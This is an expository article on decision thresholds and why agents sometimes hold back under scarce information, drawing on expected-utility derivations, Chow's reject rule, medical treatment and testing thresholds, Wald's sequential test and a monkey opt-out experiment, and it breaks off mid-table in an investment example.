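# Decision thresholds under scarce information: why agents sometimes prefer inaction

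## Acting, holding back and the threshold between them

A decision threshold is the lowest probability or level of confidence at which an agent acts rather than holds back. Doctors, investors, juries and many computer programs use such thresholds, whether or not anyone has written the number down. An agent with a high threshold and little evidence will often do nothing, because limited evidence rarely produces much confidence. Most people accept that this happens but disagree about why, and about whether it is rational.

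A hungry forager finds a berry she does not recognise. If it is edible, she gains G = 10 by eating it, in units of whatever she cares about. If it is poisonous, she loses L = 40 by eating it. If she leaves it, she stays hungry and loses c, whether or not the berry is edible. The numbers are arbitrary.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the berry is edible. The expected value of eating is the average of the two outcomes, each weighted by its probability: pG − (1 − p)L. The value of leaving the berry is −c. So she does better to eat when

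pG − (1 − p)L > −c.

Multiplying out the bracket gives p(G + L) − L > −c. Adding L to both sides and dividing by G + L gives the threshold:

p > (L − c) / (L + G).

If the forager loses nothing by leaving the berry (c = 0), she should eat it only when p is above 40/50, or 0.8. With c = 5 the threshold falls to 0.7, and with c = 30 it falls to 0.2. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that the berry is edible, she should therefore leave it when she is well fed and eat it when she is close to starving, even though the evidence is the same.

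The loss from error, L − c, is how much worse off she is if she eats a poisonous berry than if she leaves it. The loss from inaction, G + c, is the meal she forgoes by leaving an edible berry plus the hunger that follows. These add up to L + G, so the threshold is the loss from error as a share of the two losses combined.

| Price of staying hungry (c) | Cost of error (L − c) | Cost of inaction (G + c) | Threshold |
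|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 35 | 15 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |

Because the threshold is a ratio, it stays the same if both mistakes become twice as bad. High stakes alone are therefore no reason for caution, since the threshold depends on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. Doctors deciding whether to treat a patient and engineers building pattern-recognition software use versions of the same formula.

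The derivation assumes that the forager cares only about averages. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, calls such an agent risk-neutral and proves that it needs only the probabilities it gets from its observations. Colour, smell and the shape of the leaves therefore matter to the forager only through p. Simeone contrasts this with a risk-averse agent, which picks the action with the best result it can guarantee at some fixed level of probability, say 95%. Under that rule, the forager can count on a good outcome from eating only if p is at least 0.95, so that is her threshold whether c is 0 or 30. Hunger doesn't affect her decision unless it is at least as bad as the poison.

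### Where the probability comes from

Her prior probability is the one she holds before looking at the evidence, and her posterior probability is the one she holds afterwards. Suppose her prior that a bush is edible is 0.5, and she then notices that birds have pecked it. Suppose birds peck 60% of edible bushes and 20% of poisonous ones. Out of 100 bushes, 30 of the 50 edible ones and 10 of the 50 poisonous ones would have peck marks. Of these 40 pecked bushes, 30 are edible, so her posterior is 0.75. That is high enough for her to eat if c = 5 but not if c = 0. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise her posterior to 0.9, which is high enough in both cases.

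When information is scarce, an agent has few or weak observations, so her beliefs still depend mostly on her prior. This doesn't produce inaction by itself. A forager who eats a berry only when the chance of it being edible is above 0.8 will eat it without observing anything if her prior is 0.9. Scarce information leads to inaction only when the prior lies in the range of doubt, the probabilities at which no available action reaches its threshold. Suppose the forager could also dig up the bush to protect her children, and that this is worth the effort only when the chance of the berry being edible is below 0.1. Her range of doubt then runs from 0.1 to 0.8. If her prior is in the middle of that range, she needs evidence before she will either eat the berry or dig up the bush.

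The quality of the forager's probabilities also matters. Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of all the berries that a calibrated forager gives a 0.8 probability of being edible, 80% are edible. Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Simeone points out that a predictor can ignore its observations, always report the overall average, and still be perfectly calibrated. If 60% of the berries in a valley are edible and the forager says "60%" about every one, she is perfectly calibrated, but with c = 0 she will never eat. That is her best policy given what she can tell about each berry, but a forager who could distinguish the edible ones would gain an average of 6 per berry.

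### The same probability, more or less trust

Two foragers both put the chance that a berry is edible at 0.5. One is a local with records of a thousand berries from the valley, half of them edible and half poisonous, with no visible difference between them. The other arrived this morning and has never seen the plant. Eating has the same expected value for both, −15, so the formula gives them the same answer in a single choice. Both leave the berry when hunger does them no harm (c = 0), and both eat it when c = 30.

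Most people feel that the two cases differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses the same contrast with coins, comparing a fair coin that has been tossed a hundred times with a coin of unknown bias that you have never seen tossed. The balance of the evidence is even in both cases, but the amount of evidence differs. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this amount the "weight of argument". Peden (2018) recommends keeping his phrase because "weight of evidence" can also mean how strongly the evidence confirms a hypothesis, and lawyers use it for the balance of the evidence.

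One way to measure the difference is by how far new evidence would move each forager's probability that a berry is edible. Suppose both began by treating every possible share of edible berries as equally likely. One edible berry then raises the newcomer's probability from 0.5 to about 0.67, and four in a row raise it to about 0.83, past the 0.8 threshold. The same berry raises the local's from 0.5 to about 0.5005, and she would need just over 1,500 in a row to pass 0.8. Philosophers use the term resilience for this resistance to new evidence. It lets someone who reasons with single probabilities represent the difference in weight, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it does not justify preferring a bet on the familiar coin to a bet on the unfamiliar one. Justifying that preference takes something more, and one candidate is describing the newcomer's beliefs with a set of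 probabilities instead of one.

Confidence in the model is how far the agent trusts the reasoning that produced the probability. Suppose the newcomer comes from the north, where 95% of blue berries are edible, and this berry is blue. Her rule gives 0.95, well above the threshold, but she doesn't know whether it holds this far south. She could include that doubt in the probability. If she gives the rule a 60% chance of holding here, and would use 0.5 if it fails, her overall figure is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and she leaves the berry. If she gives the rule a 70% chance, the figure is 0.815 and she eats it. One of the main disagreements is whether an agent can always include distrust this way, or sometimes has no defensible figure for the trust or for the fallback.

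In practice people respond to stated confidence as well as to the probability, though low confidence doesn't always make them do less. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw forecasts at several levels of risk and decided whether to turn something off, which was the cautious choice. Low expert confidence in the forecast made them more likely to turn it off when the forecast risk was 25%, just below the level at which doing so was optimal, and less likely at 50% and 75%, which were above that level. High confidence made little difference except at 95%. Participants seem to have discounted the doubtful forecasts, so their choices depended less on the forecast risk.

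### Missing evidence and balanced evidence

A probability of 0.5 can also mean that the evidence is plentiful but conflicting, which is different from a shortage of information. The newcomer has no evidence about the berry, but a botanist might know that the plant has leaves like those of an edible family and a smell like that of a poisonous one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses who disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails.

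Machine-learning researchers make nearly the same distinction when they build classifiers that can abstain, or decline to answer. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, describes a program that sorts photographs of dogs by breed. A picture of a cat is an outlier because it is unlike anything in the training data, while a picture of a dog with the build of a retriever and the coat of a Labrador is ambiguous because more than one answer is likely. A programmer can detect outliers knowing only how the training examples are distributed, and can reject them before the classifier runs. Detecting ambiguity requires knowing the breed of each training example, and often the details of the trained model.

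In the simplest abstaining systems that Schuster describes, the classifier picks an answer as usual and the program withholds it if the certainty is below a preset threshold. This works for the ambiguous dog but can fail for the cat, because a classifier trained only on dogs may still assign a high probability to "husky". The northern forager's 0.95 is the same kind of error.

The two situations also call for different remedies. If all the training photographs date from summer and the program rejects a dog in the snow, the obvious fix is to collect winter photographs. If two breeds overlap in every feature the program measures, more pictures of the same sort will not separate them, and someone has to find a new feature or accept the uncertainty. Conflict can sometimes be resolved, though. With the two witnesses, it might be enough to find out which of them had a better view of the coin.

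### Four kinds of inaction

So far "leaving the berry" has stood for everything other than eating it, which includes at least four options. The forager can refuse the berry and walk on for good. She can wait, keeping the choice open until tomorrow. She can ask someone who knows the valley. Or she can keep to the status quo, which is whatever continues if she does not choose a change. An argument for one of these options often does not support the others.

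Asking is the clearest case. Suppose p is 0.6 and c is 0. Eating is then worth −10 and refusing is worth 0. If a neighbour can always tell the berries apart, asking him is worth 6 minus his fee, since she then eats only the good ones. So asking beats refusing at any fee below 6. Without the neighbour, this advantage disappears, though refusing is still better than eating. Simeone allows for both refusing and asking when scoring an agent that abstains. One can penalise the agent for not acting, or credit it with the result of what the human or larger system it defers to does next. The two methods can rank the same agent quite differently.

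Waiting, unlike refusing, depends on the berry still being there tomorrow and on the forager learning something in the meantime. But refusing can still be unsafe. Simeone calls an action "safe" if it carries a guarantee about its result in every state of the world compatible with the observations. Walking past a berry has such a guarantee when the forager has dinner waiting at home, but not in a famine.

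Keeping the status quo is easily confused with doing nothing. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, group them together by defining the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". But the two differ whenever things will change unless someone intervenes. If an investor's manager proposes to switch his shares and he doesn't object, he has done nothing, yet he ends up with different shares.

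Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, tested whether people prefer inaction or the status quo. They asked 50 people to choose between pairs of options, such as two medical insurance policies, and varied independently which option was the current one and which would come about without action. When people reversed their choice because the option requiring action had changed, 72% of the reversals favoured inaction. When they reversed it because the current option had changed, 51% favoured the status quo, which is indistinguishable from chance. These were hypothetical choices in one small study, so the percentages are weak evidence. But the design shows that people can prefer not to act without being attached to the status quo.

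Psychologists also distinguish kinds of inaction by cause. The review *The psychology of doing nothing* (2003) identifies four effects: putting off a choice, bias towards the status quo, bias towards omissions, and "inaction inertia", or passing up a chance because one has already missed a better one. It attributes them to both cost-benefit calculation and emotion, so the same behaviour may be sensible in one person and a mistake in another.

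An observer could also miss the difference between indifference and indecision. A forager at exactly 0.8, with c = 0, is indifferent because she has compared the options and they tie. If the berry were slightly tastier, with G = 11 instead of 10, the threshold would drop to about 0.78 and she would eat. An undecided forager has not reached a comparison, and a slightly tastier berry may leave her still undecided. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, insists that indecision is not a kind of indifference.

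If the forager's hunger is set at c = 20, the threshold is 0.4. Her probability is 0.5, based on almost nothing, and she still leaves the berry. When thin information stops an agent from acting, the reason could be the costs, the prospect of learning, distrust in the model, or a bias. If the reason is the costs, she must value something differently from the figures above, and counting the poison as worse than 50 would be enough. If she hopes to learn more, she should eat once she hears that the bush will be gone by morning and that nobody can advise her before then. If she distrusts her estimate, a thousand observations that left it at exactly 0.5 could persuade her to eat. If she has a bias against acting, she might accept the berry if someone else had already put it in her bowl.

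## The view that the costs of error and inaction settle the matter

According to expected-utility theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected value. Doing nothing is one of the options, and the agent should choose it when its consequences are better on average than those of the alternatives. On this view, a threshold only summarises the costs of error and inaction. Hunger lowers the forager's threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 by changing one number in her calculation, without changing her attitude to evidence.

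The main argument for the view is that any other threshold does worse on average. Suppose the costs put the forager's threshold at 0.8 (c = 0), but she uses 0.9 to be careful. She will then leave a berry with a 0.85 chance of being edible, although eating it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5 on average. Over a hundred such berries she gives up about 250. If she is bold and uses 0.7, she will eat berries with a 0.75 chance of being edible and lose an average of 2.5 on each. Extra caution and extra boldness are therefore mistakes of the same kind, and anyone who recommends extra caution has to say which cost is missing from the calculation.

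This argument works best for choices that an agent makes many times, because averages matter less to someone who chooses once. For single choices, defenders of the view appeal to axioms of rational choice. *Rational decision making in medicine* (2018) describes expected utility as the only known theory of choice that satisfies all of them. That won't persuade a critic who rejects one of the axioms, since expected-utility theory follows from them. But the theory can accommodate the common worry that the figures understate how much the forager dreads poisoning. If they do, she can count poisoning as a loss of more than 40, which will raise her threshold.

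### Chow's rule

The simplest version of the threshold comes from machines that read printed text. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading characters blurred by worn print or electronic noise as a decision problem. The machine can name the character or reject it, which usually means leaving it for a person to read. Someone assigns a cost to each result, and the best machine has the lowest expected cost.

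Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d. If the machine's best guess has a posterior probability of m, answering costs 1 − m on average and rejecting costs d. So the machine should reject when 1 − m is greater than d, or in other words when

m < 1 − d.

If having a person check a character costs a tenth as much as misreading it, d is 0.1 and the machine should reject the character whenever the probability of its best guess is below 0.9. Highleyman (1962) describes the same case with any costs for errors and rejections, where d is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. The forager's formula, (L − c) / (L + G), gives the same threshold when G is 0, L is 1 and c equals d. Some scoring rules for language models use the same arithmetic.

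Only the probability of the best guess matters under this rule. If a smudge has an 85% chance of being a 3, the machine rejects it whether the other 15% belongs entirely to 8 or is spread over all the remaining digits. Rejection is also worth using only when d is fairly small. With two possible answers, the best guess always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a machine for which d is 0.5 or more should always answer.

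In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow examined how errors and rejections trade off under the best rule. Raising the threshold reduces errors, but avoiding each further error means discarding more correct answers. At a threshold of 0.9, the machine would read borderline characters correctly nine times out of ten, so rejecting 100 of them prevents 10 errors and discards 90 correct answers. At a threshold of 0.99, preventing 10 errors means discarding 990 correct answers.

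### The treatment threshold

Doctors use a version that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out its derivation. A doctor has to treat a patient or not, and no further tests are available. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, H the net harm of treating someone who does not, and p the probability that this patient has it. Treating is better when pB > (1 − p)H, which gives

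p > H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H).

If treatment does 19 times as much good to a sick patient as harm to a healthy one, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it does four times as much harm as good, the threshold is 80%, the same as for the well-fed forager. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives medical examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill and they need to act quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lesion in the lung. Pauker and Kassirer later extended the model to cases where a test is available, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* describes a middle range of probabilities in which the doctor should test before deciding.

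Djulbegovic and colleagues work through an example with rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Investigators in the EINSTEIN trial gave either rivaroxaban or a placebo to patients who had already had a clot and 6 or 12 months of treatment. Another clot occurred in 42 of 594 patients on the placebo (7.1%) and 8 of 602 on the drug (1.3%), a reduction of about 81%. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. For a patient who minds a bleed exactly as much as a clot, the drug is worth taking if 81.2% of her risk of another clot is more than 4.8%, which means her risk without treatment must be above 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%. The average patient in the trial, with a risk of 7.1%, should therefore take the drug, while a patient with a risk of 5% should not.

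That verdict changes with the patient's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite research in which most patients considered a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot. This lowers the threshold to 4.4%, so the patient with a 5% risk should take the drug. Some patients would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers their threshold to 0.3%. A doctor may therefore be right to treat one patient and not another with the same medical evidence.

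The example also shows why defenders of the view give inaction no special status. These patients had been on treatment for months, so one could describe stopping as the action and continuing as inaction. The threshold is 5.9% under either description, because it depends only on the consequences.

The 5.9% threshold applies to the risk of another clot in patients who have certainly had one, not to the probability that a patient has a clot now. Djulbegovic and colleagues also put the trial's figures into the formula for an uncertain diagnosis, treating a new clot as the disease. This gives a threshold of 0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071), or 83%, so a doctor would withhold the drug from someone with a 75% chance of having a clot. The researchers reject this figure because it counts the clot twice, once as the disease and once as the harm that the drug prevents.

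More generally, the formula can't be used until somebody specifies the costs and benefits, which *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* calls its major limitation. One can instead infer the ratio of benefit to harm from people's decisions. *Estimation of therapeutic threshold for tuberculosis* reports that, when health workers judged written cases, their threshold for starting treatment was 27.7% in clinics and 37.7% in the community. Those are the thresholds they would use if they took the benefit of treatment to be 2.6 times the harm in clinics and 1.7 times in the community. But every threshold between 0 and 1 matches some ratio of benefit to harm, so this method can make any amount of caution look reasonable. Finding out whether the health workers are too cautious requires an estimate of the benefit and harm that doesn't come from their own choices.

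### How scarce evidence produces inaction

Suppose a mechanic knows that a fault has one of two causes, which she considers equally likely. Each reading she takes points to the true cause with probability 2/3, independently of the others. A reading is twice as likely if the cause it points to is the true one, so it doubles the odds in favour of that cause. If k more readings point to one cause than to the other, the odds in its favour are 2^k to 1.

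If her threshold for starting a repair is 0.95, she needs odds of at least 19 to 1. A lead of four readings gives only 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. A lead of five gives 32 to 1, or 0.97. So she cannot act before the fifth reading. If many mechanics each take five readings of faults like this one, their results will divide as follows.

| Split of the five readings | Share of mechanics | Probability of the favoured cause |
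|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 14% | 0.97 |
| 4–1 | 37% | 0.89 |
| 3–2 | 49% | 0.67 |

About 14% of the agents start a repair, and 97% of those have identified the right cause. The other 86% do nothing. If they had all acted on their best guess, 76% would have been right.

Whether the mechanics were sensible to hold back depends on what it cost them. Suppose a wrong repair costs 1 and holding back costs 0.05, which by Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.95. The mechanics then lose 0.047 on average, compared with 0.21 if they all act on their best guesses. But if holding back costs 0.3, mechanics who keep the 0.95 threshold lose 0.26 on average, which is worse than guessing. The right threshold is then 0.7, at which mechanics with a 4–1 split would also start a repair and the average loss would be 0.19.

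With a threshold of 0.8, a lead of two readings is enough for a mechanic to act. After two readings, 5/9 of the mechanics act, and 80% of those are right. The remaining 4/9 have one reading for each cause, so they are back at even odds and do nothing.

This kind of inaction becomes less common as evidence accumulates. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) proves that the rejection rate falls exponentially with the number of independent observations. Among mechanics with a threshold of 0.95 who look only at their final tally, about a third would still hold back after 20 readings and about 4% after 50.

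The mechanic starts at 0.5, which is below both of her thresholds. The forager shows what happens when the starting belief is above the threshold. Take the newcomer, who treats every possible share of edible berries as equally likely, and suppose she watches other people eat n of the berries without harm. If the share of edible berries is s, the chance of n edible ones in a row is s to the power n, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all the possible shares. The chance of n + 1 in a row averages 1/(n + 2). Dividing the chance of n + 1 by the chance of n gives the probability that the next berry is edible:

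(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Statisticians call this the rule of succession. It gives 0.5 with no observations. Three edible berries bring it to exactly 0.8, so the newcomer needed four to pass that threshold. She would need 19 to pass a threshold of 0.95 and 99 to pass 0.99.

If going hungry is a loss of 20, however, her threshold is 0.4, and she doesn't need to see anyone else eat the berry safely first. She eats it because she has no evidence against it. If she saw one person fall ill from eating it, her probability that it is safe would drop to 1/3 and she would leave it, so here more evidence can lead to inaction. As with the range of doubt, scarcity of evidence favours inaction only when the threshold is above the starting belief.

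### Monkeys that could decline to answer

Animals behave in a way that partly fits this account. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, trained two rhesus monkeys to judge which of two directions a display of dots was moving in. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. The task was harder when a smaller share moved together or when the display, which lasted between 100 and 900 milliseconds, was shorter. A monkey answered by moving its eyes to one of two targets. It got a drink if it was correct, and no drink and a short wait if it was wrong.

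On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had vanished. Choosing it always earned a drink, on average 79% as large as the one for a correct answer. The monkeys could not tell in advance whether this option would appear, so they had to judge the motion on every trial.

Over 150,558 trials, the monkeys took the sure drink more often when the motion was weak or brief. They answered more accurately when they had turned down the sure drink than when the researchers had not offered it. This was true at almost every level of difficulty, and also when the researchers replayed identical sequences of dots. The monkeys therefore seem to have been responding to how clear the evidence was to them on that particular trial, rather than simply avoiding displays that looked difficult.

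Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons whose activity tracks the evidence for one direction or the other. When the activity was at an intermediate level before the third target appeared, the monkeys were more likely to take the sure drink. In a simple model that accounts for most of these findings, evidence builds up until it reaches a bound or the display ends, and the monkey opts out if its odds of being right are below a fixed criterion. The researchers fitted the model to how often the monkeys opted out and to their accuracy when they could not opt out. Its predictions then accounted for about 95% of the variation in accuracy on trials where the monkeys declined the sure drink.

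It is harder to tell whether the monkeys used the best threshold. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the sure drink 0.79, a monkey that maximises its average reward should opt out when its chance of being right is below 0.79, or below a slightly higher value if it dislikes the wait after an error. The fitted criterion is 0.591 in log odds, but Kiani and Shadlen do not state the base of the logarithm. In base ten, the criterion is a probability of about 0.80, which is almost exactly the best threshold. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.64, and the monkeys gambled too often.

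The researchers also adjusted the size of the sure drink so that the monkeys would take it on nearly half of the trials. This assumes that reward affects the threshold, but they did not report how much changing the reward moved it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that monkeys use a threshold than that costs set it correctly. A bias against acting probably does not explain the monkeys' choices, since opting out required an eye movement, just as answering did.

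### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow proved that his rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections if the posterior probabilities are known exactly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that the rule can fall short of the best trade-off when these probabilities are estimated.

Suppose a program identifies crops in aerial images, and the costs of error and inaction justify a threshold of 0.8. When it answers "carrots" with a stated probability of 0.85, it is right only 70% of the time. When it answers "potatoes" with a stated probability of 0.75, it is right 85% of the time. The program should give only the potato answers, but with this threshold it gives only the carrot answers. No single threshold fixes this, because one above 0.85 rejects both kinds of answer, one at or below 0.75 accepts both,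 and one in between accepts only the carrot answers.

As a remedy, Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class. With 0.9 for carrots and 0.7 for potatoes, the program would make the right decision in both cases. They report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single one. This is a weak guarantee, because setting all the class thresholds to the same value gives Chow's rule. The value of the extra thresholds depends on how much accuracy they add in practice.

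To find out, Fumera and colleagues took 10,944 pixels from images of farmland near Feltwell in England, covering five classes: sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. They trained two kinds of classifier on 5,124 of the pixels and tested them on the other 5,820, with rejection rates of up to 20%. Separate thresholds for each class gave higher accuracy than a single threshold with both classifiers. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the same test pixels on which they measured accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds will usually fit a given set of data better than one, so the results don't show how large the gain would be on new images.

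A defender of the expected-utility view can accept all of this. In the crop example, the costs still imply a threshold of 0.8 on the true probability of being right, and the mistake is in the program's estimates. If its designer knows that a stated 0.85 for carrots means 0.7, she can correct the estimate and keep the single threshold, and the program will make the same decisions as it would with two thresholds. Both fixes require a record of past answers that someone has checked. An agent with scarce information may have no such record, and then it knows what its threshold should be but not whether its probabilities are accurate enough to compare with it.

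## The view that holding back buys time to learn

Under the threshold formula, the forager either eats the berry now or leaves it for good. If she can learn more before deciding, she may be right to turn down a berry that is worth eating on average.

Suppose she isn't hungry (c = 0) and has a test that always gives the right answer but reduces her payoff by 2. She will eat the berry if the test shows it is edible and leave it otherwise, so testing is worth 10p − 2. Eating without testing is worth 10p − 40(1 − p), or 50p − 40, and refusing is worth 0. Testing is better than refusing when p is above 0.2. It is better than eating without testing when 10p − 2 > 50p − 40, which is true when p is below 0.95.

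| Chance that the berry is edible | Refuse | Test first | Eat now | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −35 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | −15 | Test |
| 0.9 | 0 | 7 | 5 | Test |
| 0.97 | 0 | 7.7 | 8.5 | Eat |

At 0.9, eating is worth 5, but the forager should hold back because testing is worth 7. The option to test has raised her threshold for eating from 0.8 to 0.95, although the benefit of the berry and the harm from the poison haven't changed. Between 0.2 and 0.8, she now tests the berry instead of walking away.

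The value of information is the average gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. At 0.9 the forager would eat without the test, so the test helps only in the one case in ten where it saves her from a loss of 40, which makes it worth 4 before the fee. At 0.5 she would refuse without the test, so the test is worth 5 because it gives her an even chance of a meal she would have missed. The test is worth the most, 8, at her original threshold of 0.8. If the fee were higher than that, she should never use the test.

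This is consistent with expected-utility theory, in which testing is one more option with its own drawbacks and benefits. But when testing is an option, the amount of evidence matters in a way it didn't when the only choices were eating and refusing.

### Why scarce evidence makes waiting worth more

Suppose the newcomer and the local now both put the chance of a berry being edible at about 0.83. The newcomer has seen four people eat the berries without harm. The local has records of a thousand berries, about 833 of them edible. Eating is worth about 1.7 to each, and each could first watch one more person eat.

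If that person falls ill, the newcomer's probability drops to 5/7, or 0.71, and she doesn't eat the berry. If the person stays well, it rises to 6/7, and eating is then worth about 2.9. She expects the person to stay well five times in six, so watching first is worth about 2.4, or 0.7 more than eating at once. The local's probability hardly moves, so she will eat the berry regardless of what happens to the other person, and watching is worth nothing to her.

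The newcomer should therefore wait if the loss from watching is less than 0.7, while the local should not wait at all, although both face the same probability and losses. This is probably the best argument that scarce information alone can justify inaction. It works only if the newcomer can learn. If she is alone in the valley and will never see the bush again, she should eat the berry, just as the local does.

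### Testing before treating

The same reasoning produces Pauker and Kassirer's middle range, in which the doctor should test before deciding. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, calls the bottom of this range the "testing" threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and the top the "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing.

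Medical tests make mistakes, so the formulas need two more quantities. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of sick patients whom the test identifies as sick, and specificity (Sp) is the share of healthy patients whom it identifies as healthy. With B and H as the benefit and harm of treatment, and t as the cost and harm of the test itself, testing is worth

p × Se × B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H − t.

Setting this equal to zero, the value of withholding treatment, gives the testing threshold. Setting it equal to pB − (1 − p)H, the value of treating at once, gives the test-treatment threshold. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the results in this form:

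testing threshold = ((1 − Sp)H + t) / ((1 − Sp)H + Se × B)

test-treatment threshold = (Sp × H − t) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se)B)

A perfect test with B = 10, H = 40 and t = 2 brings back the forager's 0.2 and 0.95.

Suppose that treatment does nine times as much good to a sick patient as harm to a healthy one (B = 9, H = 1). Without a test, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 10%. Suppose a test is then available with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% and a burden of 0.1 on the same scale. The testing threshold is 0.3/8.3, or about 4%, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.7/1.7, or about 41%. For a patient with a 20% chance of disease, treating at once is worth 1.0 and testing first is worth 1.36. A positive result would raise her probability to 53% and a negative one would lower it to 3%, which are on opposite sides of the 10% threshold, so the result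 decides whether she gets treated.

If the patient's chance of disease were 50% before the test, the same test would be useless even if it were free. A negative result would leave her with an 11% chance of disease, which is still above the 10% treatment threshold, so the doctor would treat her anyway. The National Academies give a similar example, an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. With a treatment threshold of 80%, the result would determine whether to treat, even though many doctors would think the difference too small to bother with. They would be right if the threshold were 50%, because they would treat the patient after either result.

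Doctors sometimes have good reason to avoid even a simple test. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* reports a testing threshold of 1.8% for a suspected clot in the lung, calculated by Pauker and Kassirer's method. The usual first step is a blood test, but a positive result requires a CT scan, which does more harm than good for patients below this threshold. In 2004, Kline and colleagues devised a checklist of eight criteria to identify these patients. Among low-risk patients who met all eight, 1.4% had a clot. That is below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 3%, so the true rate could be above it.

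### Deciding when to stop

An agent that collects evidence piece by piece has to decide when it has enough. The Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* credits the statistician Abraham Wald with the first attempt at this "stopping problem", in 1945. His sequential probability ratio test chooses between two hypotheses, A and B. After each observation, the investigator divides the observation's probability under A by its probability under B, takes the logarithm, and adds the result to a running total. She keeps observing until the total reaches either an upper bound, when she accepts A, or a lower bound, when she accepts B.

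The bounds come from the error rates she will tolerate. If α is the acceptable chance of choosing A when B is true, and β the acceptable chance of choosing B when A is true, the bounds are

upper: ln((1 − β)/α)

lower: ln(β/(1 − α)).

The mechanic from the previous section, whose readings point to the true cause of a fault two times out of three, can use this test. Each reading adds ln 2, or 0.69, to her running total or subtracts it. If she tolerates a 5% chance of error in either direction, her bounds are plus and minus ln 19, or 2.94. A lead of four, meaning four more readings for one cause than for the other, gives 2.77, and a lead of five gives 3.47, so she needs five. If wrongly blaming cause A were much worse than wrongly blaming cause B, she might allow a 1% chance of the first error and a 10% chance of the second. She would then need a lead of seven to blame A but only four to blame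 B.

When each mechanic stopped after five readings, 86% of them fell short of a lead of five and did nothing. With Wald's test, they continue until they reach that lead, and all of them eventually make a repair. This takes about 14 readings on average, and 97% of the repairs are right. A mechanic who fixed the number of readings in advance would need 31 to be at least as accurate. However, about one in twenty mechanics using Wald's test will still be undecided after 31 readings.

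Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how much it reduces the average sample compared with a test whose sample size is fixed in advance. They assumed that evidence arrives continuously, which approximates many tests with separate observations. When the two tolerated error rates are equal, the reduction is between 36% and 75%. It is 51% at an error rate of 5%, and reaches 70% only at an error rate of about two in ten million. When the two error rates differ, the reduction can almost disappear if the true hypothesis is the one that takes longer to establish.

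The proof also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. If the fault has some third cause, and the readings are equally likely to point to A or B, the mechanic will take 25 readings on average to reach a lead of five and will then blame A or B at random. An agent that waits for a clear answer may therefore wait longest when its evidence favors neither hypothesis. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that when the truth lies between the two hypotheses, the test can need more observations on average than a test with a fixed sample size.

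### Choices that cannot be undone

The argument for waiting is strongest when one option is permanent and the other is not. Arrow and Fisher applied it to the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry did so separately the same year. A government that preserves a valley this year can still develop it next year, but it cannot undo development. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's value, preserving it has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

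Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Siddiqui works through one of their examples in *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets*. A firm can build a factory for $1,600 that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $200 now. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

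If the firm builds now, it pays $1,600, earns $200 immediately, and then expects an average of $200 a year, which is worth $2,000 today. Its average profit is therefore $600. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its average profit is $773. The right to wait is worth the difference, $173.

| | Price rises | Price falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $1,600 | −$400 | $600 |
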